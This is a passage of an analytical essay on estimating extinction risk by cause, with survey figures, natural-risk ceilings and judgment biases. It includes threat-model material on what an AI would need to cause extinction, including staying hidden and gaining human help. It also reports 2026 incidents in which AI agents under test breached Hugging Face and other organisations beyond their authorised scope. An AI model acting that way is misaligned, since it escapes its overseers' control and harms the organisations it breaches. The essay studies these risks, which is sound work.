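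In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied the separate question of whether an AI could physically kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They concluded that launching every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out an engineered pandemic, or a hidden industrial effort to overheat the planet with gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide, though neither could happen by accident and both would be immensely difficult.

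According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. His team didn't ask whether an AI would try, so the study gives no probability. The study is also less informative about a world in which AI has already taken over, because such an AI would control the physical systems and have little need to hide. Only its objective and its ability to carry on without people would remain in question.

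In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, one participant adds that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry, since it could take billions of years. This is a strong point about eventual extinction, but a forecast to 2100 covers only the start of that period. Greenblatt's 25% estimate is for the 300 years after a takeover. If the risk were constant and the takeover came in 2060, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1 − 0.75^(40/300), or about 4%. The danger is probably greatest early on, while people can still resist, so a figure between 4% and 25% would be consistent with his view.

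### What the surveys asked

Surveys rarely separate extinction from loss of control. In autumn 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw at most one of three wordings:

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% | 1,321 |
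| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% | 655 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% | 661 |

Losing control of AI, the event in the last wording, is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than the broader event in the first wording. Yet its median was twice as high. Adding a 100-year deadline didn't change the median. The answers seem to reflect a general level of worry more than a calculation about the exact event.

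The same problem affects a more recent survey of people who work on these risks. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", with individual answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Another thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause and had mostly been thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, which would usually fall under escalation in the three-way split. A third didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future. The question also covered every cause, so the 25% isn't strictly a forecast about AI.

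The respondents were also a selected group. The organisers invited leaders in the field, most of whom had presumably chosen this work because they thought the risk was high, and the results include only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic complained that the invitations favoured people who already agreed with each other.

Public figures' estimates have the same ambiguity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "p(doom)" to mean the probability of literal extinction, while others use it for the probability of civilisational collapse or loss of control. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20% and says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

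To use any of these figures in a split, the forecaster has to multiply by the missing step:

| Chance of losing control | Chance that everyone then dies | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (superforecasters' premises) | 4% (Greenblatt, spread evenly over 300 years) | 0.02% |
| 5.4% (Carlsmith, 2021) | 25% (Greenblatt) | 1.4% |
| 25% (summit attendees) | 78% (Levin) | 20% |

The bottom row is too high even for a pessimist, because its 25% includes other causes and its 78% includes cases in which a small remnant survives. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% lies between the first two rows. The first factor grows 50-fold from the top row to the bottom, and the second grows about 20-fold. The second factor therefore accounts for nearly as much of the disagreement as the first, although surveys leave it out.

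### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things that nobody had authorised. Axios describes recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and compares them to the rogue AI that some people fear could lead to doomsday. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests its staff had misconfigured.

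These incidents are evidence for the middle steps of Carlsmith's chain. They show that developers build and run systems that act in ways nobody intended, and that such systems can get past barriers. But the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and breaking into a company during a test falls far short of taking permanent power. The agents also depended on their developers' computers.

Suppose a forecaster starts with Carlsmith's 40% probability for the third premise and thinks that incidents like these are three times as likely if it is true. Bayes' rule raises that probability to 67%, and the chance of losing control rises from 5.4% to 9.0%. The incidents could also make people more careful. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cappelen and colleagues argue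 that accidents may help humanity survive by making a ban more likely. If greater caution lowers the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 24%, the chance of losing control falls back to 5.4%.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That supports a very low estimate for extinction this year, but a forecast to 2100 depends mostly on systems that don't exist yet. The incidents, such as a break-in at a software company, also provide very little evidence about the last step, which is whether an AI that ruled the world would let anyone live.

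## Estimating what is left: accidents, natural disasters and causes nobody listed

The causes left after escalation and unusual actors are natural disasters and pandemics, accidents by well-meaning people, several failures at once, and causes nobody has listed. The evidence gets worse in roughly that order. Humanity's long survival limits how high estimates of natural risk can plausibly be, but nobody can collect data on a cause they haven't thought of.

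### What past survival rules out

A forecaster could estimate the natural risk by adding up asteroids, volcanoes and so on, but the list might be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided the problem by starting from how long *Homo sapiens* has already lasted, which is at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk from nature is μ and stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The risk that would have given our ancestors only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years is

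μ = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.

Anything higher is hard to square with the fact that we are here. Someone who wants to be almost certain can replace 10% with one in a million, which raises the ceiling to 1 in 14,000. A longer record lowers it:

| Survival record | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of lasting so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
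|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the risks in the middle column come to about 0.11%, 0.07% and 0.01%. The last row should be treated with some caution, because the genus survived while several of its species died out. But the fossil record gives a similar figure. The median species among humans and their extinct relatives lasted about 620,000 years, which at a constant rate implies an annual risk of about 1 in 900,000. High estimates for mammals in general are about 1 in 560,000 per year.

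Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that survivorship bias is unlikely to explain humanity's long record. Only a species that survived could do this calculation, but one that survived by luck would usually have a short record. If nature wiped out species like ours after 1,000 years on average, and science typically took a million years to develop, the rare species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and its scientists would typically look back on only about 1,000 years. In the simplest version of this model, the bias raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two.

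The reply fails if a species always needs about 200,000 years to develop science. Every scientist would then see a survival record at least that long and could learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe. The evidence from other mammals is a better answer, because their survival had little effect on whether anyone would exist to study them.

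More seriously, the ceiling holds only for dangers that are no worse now than in the Stone Age. That is true of asteroids and volcanoes but may not be true of pandemics. Air travel spreads disease faster, although medicine has also improved. According to Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, this is why Ord doesn't class even "naturally" arising pandemics as a natural risk.

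The ceiling is still useful for pandemics. A forecaster who gives natural disease a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to think that modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest ceiling allows, or 870 times as dangerous as the strictest. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician interviewed for Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, doubts that a pandemic alone could kill everyone, because some people would resist the infection.

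### Accidents and the case of mirror bacteria

Past survival can limit our estimate of the risk from an accident only if the same kind of event already happens in nature. Cosmic rays regularly collide at much higher energies than particle colliders reach without destroying the Earth, which is evidence against some people's worry that a collider might create something that does. We have no such record for organisms that evolution never produced.

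Snyder-Beattie gives accidents 5% because he thinks a disease would be deadly enough only if someone intended harm. Mirror bacteria are the one exception he allows, and a good test of that view. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms of the most important ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2024 Adamala and other leading biologists called for a halt to work on making one, arguing that such bacteria would probably escape natural predators and immune systems and could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

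If they are right, an organism could be deadly enough to cause human extinction without anyone intending harm. The danger would come from a basic property of the organism that its makers had chosen for other reasons. Isolated communities that might escape an ordinary pandemic could also lose their crops.

But the case is compatible with a weaker version of Snyder-Beattie's view, in which dangerous accidents are possible but rare. The exception is an organism unlike anything in nature, and scientists noticed the danger before anyone built it. How reassuring this is depends on how often scientists notice such dangers in time. If they catch nine in ten, they miss one for every nine they catch, but if they catch only half, they miss as many as they catch.

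Forecasters can learn more from ordinary laboratory escapes about how accidents start than about how they end. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord writes that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory, so the actions of people at one laboratory may have killed more than 25 million people. That is only about 0.3% of humanity. To estimate the chance that a pandemic would cause extinction, forecasters have to rely on assumptions such as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one in 10,000.

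### Several failures at once

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, thinks extinction would come from several disasters combined. In past mass extinctions and collapses of societies, he told Scientific American, "it's never just one thing that happens". In one scenario, climate change damages farming, an attempt to engineer the climate goes wrong, resources run short in a world with many nuclear powers, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever spread as far north as Canada.

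History supports his account of how disasters build up. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post, counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. Many of the disasters it examines had several causes. Famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death reached them, and drought, hunger and disease caused many of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China.

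These events suggest that disasters trigger other disasters, but none came close to killing everyone, so they don't show that a combination could. Triggering matters a great deal to the estimate. Suppose three disasters each have a 10% chance of happening in a given century. If they are independent, the chance that all three strike in the same decade is about 0.001%. If the first has a 30% chance of triggering the second, and the second has a 30% chance of triggering the third, the chance of all three happening this way is 10% × 30% × 30% = 0.9%.

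Kemp's view makes it hard to split the risk by single cause. If an extinction needed a famine, a pandemic and a war, preventing any one of them would have saved humanity. A forecaster could assign all of the risk to each, for a total of 300%. The first-match rule keeps the total at 100% by counting this case only under escalation, because it involves a war. Only combinations with no war and no unusual actor go in the residual, so its share could be small even if nearly every extinction needed a famine or an epidemic. In that case, the small share would be a poor reason to neglect famines or epidemics.

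Climate change shows the difference between a cause's direct risk and its total effect on risk. Ord estimated a 0.1% chance that it would directly cause an existential catastrophe within a century, according to a database of published estimates compiled by Aird (2020). But he guessed that total existential risk over a century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower without climate change, partly because international tensions would ease.

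### Two ways to estimate the unlisted causes

A forecaster can estimate the unlisted part directly by asking how likely it is that something outside the list ends humanity. Someone listing the threats to humanity in 1926 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and probably AI. These omissions are a reason not to set the estimate near zero, although none of them has caused extinction so far.

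Direct estimates of unlisted causes mislead when the category has no clear boundary. Pamlin and Armstrong, whose 2015 figures are also in Aird's database, gave "an uncertain risk" a 0.5% chance of ending humanity or permanently ending civilisation within 100 years, a hundred times their 0.005% for nuclear war. But their category includes dangers they could name, such as physics experiments and the search for extraterrestrial life. Splitting the risk by actor also makes double counting possible, because a weapon that nobody has invented yet belongs in one of the other two groups if a cult or an army uses it. Of the unknown causes, the residual needs to include only those that fall into neither group.

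The alternative is to estimate the total separately and subtract the listed causes. This works well when there is independent evidence for the total. Humanity's past survival, for example, puts an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If that limit is 0.11% a century and a forecaster assigns 0.01% to known natural hazards, unknown ones can add at most 0.10%.

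Subtracting the listed causes from the total gives an unreliable remainder when that remainder is small compared with the uncertainty in the total. If the total is 1% and the listed causes add up to 0.9%, the remainder is 0.1%. Raising the total to 1.1% doubles the remainder, and lowering it to 0.9% leaves nothing.

The 2008 Oxford survey shows how much the answer can depend on the arithmetic. The median participant put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%. The medians for the listed causes were:

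- 5% for superintelligent AI
- 5% for nanotechnology weapons, built from molecule-sized machines
- 4% for wars
- 2% for an engineered pandemic
- 1% for nuclear wars
- 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident
- 0.05% for a natural pandemic
- 0.03% for nuclear terrorism

These probabilities add up to about 17.6%, which leaves 1.4 points for everything else. But "wars" presumably includes nuclear wars, and counting those only once leaves 2.4 points. If the forecaster also treats the causes as independent and multiplies the chances of surviving each one, the unlisted causes need a probability of about 4% to bring the total to 19%. None of these remainders is reliable, because the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total.

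### Ord's list

Ord directly estimated the risk from unlisted causes. His 2020 list, from *The Precipice*, gives the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. The last two columns of the table below are not his.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Share of the sum | Place in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% | Unusual actors |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% | Divided among all three groups |
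| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 18% | Residual, unless someone attacks |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 11% | Residual, unless someone attacks |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Mostly ordinary escalation |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Residual |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Residual |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | Residual |
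| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | Residual |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0005% | Residual |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | Under 0.000001% | Residual |

Ord gives a total of about one in six. Simple addition gives 19.0%, which is closer to one in five, but it double-counts futures in which more than one of these catastrophes would have happened. If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

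0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 82.2%

(the last two rows are too small to matter). That leaves 17.8%, or about one in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's figure.

The "unforeseen" and "other" rows together come to 5.3 percentage points, which is 28% of the sum and 53 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. "Other" covers nanotechnology, dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments. People would still be alive in a dystopia, so at least part of that row doesn't belong in an estimate of extinction.

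Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which means a range of about 1% to 10% for unforeseen risks. Aird thinks even this suggests more precision than the topic allows.

About four years after the book, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Emissions were well below the worst-case path, and scientists had become more confident that doubling carbon dioxide would not cause extreme warming. Russia had invaded Ukraine, a new arms race looked likely, and funding for arms control had collapsed. Ord had originally put each risk at 1 in 1,000, so even tripling the figure for nuclear war would add only 0.2 percentage points to the total.

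He thought some changes in AI had lowered the risk and others had raised it. Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, though he expected that people could turn them into agents, which developers have since done. But the largest companies in the world had started racing each other to develop AI.

### Samotsvety's list

In 2024, seven forecasters from Samotsvety made a list with a far lower threshold. They estimated the chance that each cause would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years.

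| Cause | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Unintentional biological or chemical disaster | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% |
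| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2% to 2% |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% |
| Shutdown of a simulation we live in | 0.13% | 0.001% to 3% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | None given |
| Alien invasion | 0.00014% | 0.00000025% to 0.1% |
| Exotic physics disaster | Under about 0.000001% | None given |

(The discussion that accompanies the table gives slightly different figures for some rows, such as 25% for war.)

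One event can count in several rows. For example, if an army used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and third world war. The rows add up to about 98%, but the chance that at least one of these disasters happens is lower.

"The unexpected" ranks third partly because the threshold is low. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and many things could kill that many people. The category also covers every cause without a row of its own, including famine, ecosystem collapse and large regional conflicts, which the group had thought of but not forecast. The 21% estimate combines only four people's answers. One forecaster suggested checking how many past catastrophes would have come as a surprise, which would give the estimate a firmer basis.

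Killing everyone takes about 8,000 times as many deaths, and how much less likely that is depends heavily on the cause. A rough comparison with Ord's list shows this. At Samotsvety's rate, the chance of a natural pandemic that kills a million people in a year is about 92% over a century, while Ord gives natural pandemics a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That is about one existential catastrophe for every 9,000 such pandemics. For AI, the figures are 65% and 10%, or about one in 6.5. (Samotsvety's AI row is also broader than Ord's, since some of its forecasters included wars fought with AI.)

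Samotsvety's estimate of 21% a decade implies about a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe over a century if unexpected disasters are like natural pandemics, and about 14% if they are like AI. A forecaster can't choose between those figures without knowing what the unexpected disasters would be.

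## Combining the parts and checking that they are consistent

Suppose a forecaster has worked through each cause separately, with people and AI as separate rows, and arrived at these chances of extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary escalation | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Omnicidal people | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Misaligned AI | 2% | 76.9% |
| Residual | 0.2% | 7.7% |
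| Total | 2.6% | 100% |

The figures are illustrative, and those for war and human attackers are higher than the middle estimates in the earlier sections. The total is the sum of the rows, which is correct under only one interpretation of them.

### Adding the risks or multiplying the chances of survival

The rows can be added if each gives the chance that humanity dies out *and* that the extinction counts under that cause. Each extinction counts only once under the first-match rule, so the four chances add up to 2.6%.

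People often estimate something slightly different. Someone who specialises in AI will tend to ask how likely AI is to kill everyone by 2100 if nothing else does so first. Risks judged in this way can overlap, because a pandemic might kill everyone in 2060 in a world where AI would have done so in 2080. If the risks are independent, the forecaster should combine the chances of survival, as with Ord's list:

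1 − (0.999 × 0.997 × 0.98 × 0.998) ≈ 2.59%

The difference from 2.6% is about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any row. It matters much more for a pessimist who estimates the separate risks at 30%, 40% and 50%. These add up to an impossible 120%, but the chance of surviving all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%, so the total risk is 79%.

To turn separately judged risks into shares, the forecaster also has to estimate which cause would lead to extinction first. If each risk p is spread evenly over the period, its share is proportional to −ln(1 − p). The pessimist's three causes then have shares of 23%, 33% and 44%. In the illustrative split, AI's share rises only from 76.9% to 77.1%.

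The risks may not be independent, but this can't change the total much if the four figures are right. The total is highest, at 2.6%, if no two causes would have killed everyone in the same future. It is lowest, at 2%, if AI would also have killed everyone in every future where one of the smaller causes would have. Dependence has a much larger effect on which causes are worth preventing.

### When one danger makes another worse

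A great-power war could make misaligned AI more dangerous even if the war left billions alive. Governments at war might rush AI systems into use, skip tests and stop sharing warnings with their rivals. War would then be both a direct cause of extinction and a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of extinction from other causes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a war by 2100 and that it would double the risk from AI. If the AI risk without a war is x, the 2% in the table is an average over both cases:

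0.8x + 0.2(2x) = 1.2x = 2%

So x is about 1.67%, and the AI risk with a war is about 3.33%. Preventing the war would cut the AI risk from 2% to 1.67%, and this reduction of 0.33 percentage points is more than three times the 0.1% listed for escalation in the table. If all the escalation risk also comes from great-power wars, preventing them would remove 0.43 points, or a sixth of the total extinction risk, although escalation accounts for less than 4% of that total.

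The first-match rule counts a war that leads to a fatal AI takeover under misaligned AI, so putting it there isn't an error in the split. But to know what preventing the war is worth, a forecaster has to estimate how far the total probability of extinction would fall without it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect of war on AI:

| War multiplies AI risk by | AI risk without war | AI risk with war | Effect of preventing war on total risk |
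|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.22% | 1.11% | Rises by 0.12 points |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% | Falls by 0.10 points |
| 1.5 | 1.82% | 2.73% | Falls by 0.28 points |
| 2 | 1.67% | 3.33% | Falls by 0.43 points |
| 5 | 1.11% | 5.56% | Falls by 0.99 points |

The first row covers the possibility that a war might destroy chip factories and data centres and so delay dangerous AI. If the war halved AI risk, preventing it would slightly raise the chance of extinction, so a forecaster has to argue that the multiplier is above 1 rather than assume it. But the multiplier doesn't have to be far above 1 to matter, since a war that raised AI risk by about 26% would do as much harm through AI as through escalation.

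The multiplier also has to reflect only the extra risk that war itself causes. Deep distrust between governments might lead both to war and to reckless AI development. AI would then be more dangerous in futures with a war, but a government that prevented the war by threatening its rival could leave the distrust and most of the extra AI risk in place.

Nobody can prevent all wars, so a more realistic comparison is with halving the chance of one, from 20% to 10%. With a multiplier of 2, that removes 0.17 percentage points of AI risk and 0.05 percentage points of escalation risk. Work on AI safety would reduce the total risk by the same amount if it cut AI risk by 11%. The shares don't show which would cost less.

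A forecaster should also check whether the 2% is an average over the cases with and without war. Someone who arrived at it while picturing a peaceful century has estimated x instead. If war would double that risk, the AI row should be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%, and the total rises to 3%.

### Why medians don't add up

Most published figures are medians of many people's forecasts. A median may be a fair summary of each row and still give a nonsensical split. Suppose three forecasters agree that the chance of extinction is 3% but disagree completely about the cause:

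| | War | Pandemic | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Mean | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The median forecast is 3% for extinction overall and 0% for each cause. No forecaster assigned any probability to unlisted causes, so the 3-point gap does not measure a residual.

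The medians for the separate causes can also add up to more than the median total. If three people each give 1% to two of the three causes and 0% to a different third one, the median for every cause is 1%. These medians add up to 3%, but the median total is 2%. The remainders from the 2008 Oxford survey were unreliable because the medians for the causes need not add up to the median total.

The mean probabilities for the parts add up to the mean total if the same people answered every question and each person's own figures are consistent. But there are two ways to average a *share*. Of the two forecasters in the first section, A gave AI 0.5% out of a total of 1%, and B gave it 2% out of 10%. Their shares are 50% and 20%, which average 35%. Averaging the probabilities first gives 1.25% out of 5.5%, a share of 23%.

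The second method gives B much more influence, because B's probability of extinction is ten times A's. This weighting is correct if A and B are rival pictures of the world that are equally likely to be right, because the share is about what would have caused extinction if it happened, and extinction would be strong evidence that B was right. The first method is better for describing what a typical forecaster thinks.

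### Mean, median and geometric mean

The choice of average can change the total by a factor of ten or more. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 4.6% and the median is 1%.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four. Multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting back to a probability gives 0.55%. (The point of using odds is that the pooled chances of extinction and survival then add up to 100%, which they generally don't if one takes the geometric mean of the probabilities.)

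| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 20% | 4.6% | 1% | 0.55% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0.00001% | 4.6% | 1% | 0.14% |
| The same, but the highest is 2% | 1.0% | 1% | 0.33% |

One person's answer accounts for 87% of the mean in the first row. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the optimist's answer, and falls by three-quarters if that answer drops from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. If anyone answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others answer. The median doesn't change in either case.

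As with the curves fitted to past wars, the mean is the right choice if we treat the forecasters as rival models, each equally likely to be correct. If the five people have seen similar evidence and differ mainly because each misjudges it by some random factor, the median or the geometric mean is likely to be closer to the truth. Forecasters have no track record on extinction that could settle which assumption is right, so it makes sense to publish all the individual forecasts.

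Means are practical for splitting a probability because the means of the parts add up to the mean of the total. A forecaster who prefers the median total can divide it using the shares from the means. For example, if the median total is 1% and AI's share is 77%, AI gets 0.77%.

### Longer lists of causes

So far the individual forecasts have been taken as given, but the way someone draws up the list also affects them. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the basic formula. If exactly one of A and B is true, then

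judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. A broad category usually gets less support than its parts would get if someone named them one by one.

Suppose there are four equally plausible causes, each with a support of 1. A person judging the first compares it with "something else" and gives the three unnamed causes only half the support they would have had if they had been named. The judged probability is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Each of the other three also gets 40% when it is judged this way, so the total is 160%.

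Real totals can be about that high. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged one of four possible outcomes, and the averages were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
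- 69% for living more than ten years

The averages add up to 164%, although exactly one of these outcomes had to happen. In the experiment by Koehler and colleagues, each person judged all the options. The researchers told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, named a course the student had taken, and asked for the probability of each major in separate questions. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less.

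The totals were higher for courses like statistics, which are typical of all four subjects, than for courses like French literature, which are typical of none. Evidence that fits every option equally well should not change their probabilities, but here it raised them all. A forecaster who reads about a collapse in international trust could similarly raise the probabilities of war, terrorism and reckless AI development as explanations of the same imagined extinction.

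The estimate for the residual is especially sensitive to which possibilities are listed by name. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

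In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had found the same problem with diagrams of why a car fails to start. Experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven branches, such as the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems", and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches. The breakdowns from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did considerably worse.

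*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully for missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, meaning that people give too little weight to causes that don't easily come to mind. The bias also came partly from doubts about which branch a cause belonged to.

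One objection is that people take the naming of a possibility as a hint that it is fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute but don't think it explains everything. The heart attack experts knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. And when one group of medical students estimated the probability that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and another group estimated the probability that he would die there, the averages were 78% and 21%. If people simply overrated whatever they were asked about, the two averages would add up to well over 100%.

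These experiments don't establish that the longer list is more accurate. Naming appendicitis may have corrected an oversight, but each of the four groups of heart attack experts overestimated the outcome it judged, compared with published frequencies. Splitting a category can also lower its judged probability if the examples are atypical. So naming six accidents in the residual row at 0.1% each doesn't justify tripling the row from 0.2% to 0.6%. The forecaster should judge the whole row again with the six in mind, and then decide whether the list reminded them of real dangers or just made the residual causes seem more likely.

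The choice of categories can also affect the shares. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that people's estimates drift towards equal probabilities for whatever categories they are given, perhaps because they start from equal shares and adjust too little. If a forecaster's answer were 70% considered judgement and 30% equal shares, escalation would rise from 3.8% to about 10% of the illustrative split, and AI would fall from 77% to 61%. If AI were divided into three rows, its total would be 69%. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, broadly supported the finding but showed that the drift depended more on context than expected. The 30% is therefore only an illustration, but the share given to a small category listed with three others may be too high.

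### Longer chains of conditions

Breaking one cause into a chain of steps can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, he listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. The win alone doesn't prove this, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the reasoning was flawed regardless of the outcome.

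Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* treats the forecast as a clear example of a general mistake. The probability for each stage has to assume that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start, so 50% is too low for the fifth. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's point that even people who know this find it hard to change their minds *enough* when they only imagine the earlier stages happening.

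The error can be large. Suppose extinction through war requires the fighting to spread worldwide, food supplies to fail almost everywhere, and the last refuges to fail too. A forecaster gives each step 20% when thinking about it on its own, and multiplies them to get 0.8%. But suppose the 20% reflects uncertainty about how fragile civilisation is. There is a 20% chance that it is fragile, in which case each step has an 80% chance, and an 80% chance that it is robust, in which case each step has a 5% chance. Each step taken alone still has a 20% chance, but the chance of all three is

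0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 10.2%,

nearly 13 times as high. If the first step happens, civilisation is probably fragile, so the second step has a 65% chance and the third 79%.

Reluctance to give high probabilities makes this worse. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that this meant about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Such numbers can sound overconfident to people who have read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 90% will give a chain of ten steps at most a 35% chance, even if each step really has a 98% chance and the whole chain therefore has an 82% chance.

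Using stages can still be reasonable. titotal points out that a long primary campaign reduces an outsider's chances, and that anyone who ignored this would have overrated earlier candidates who briefly led the polls. People who don't multiply at all tend to overestimate the probability of a series of events. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter on the psychology of intelligence analysis, explains that they often judge a story by the rough average of its steps. Three events with a 70% chance each then seem to have a 70% chance of all happening, but the actual chance is 34%. Adding a plausible fourth event can make the story more convincing, although it lowers the probability to 24%. So someone who reads a vivid AI takeover scenario as a story may overestimate its probability, while someone who multiplies cautious guesses for each step may underestimate it.

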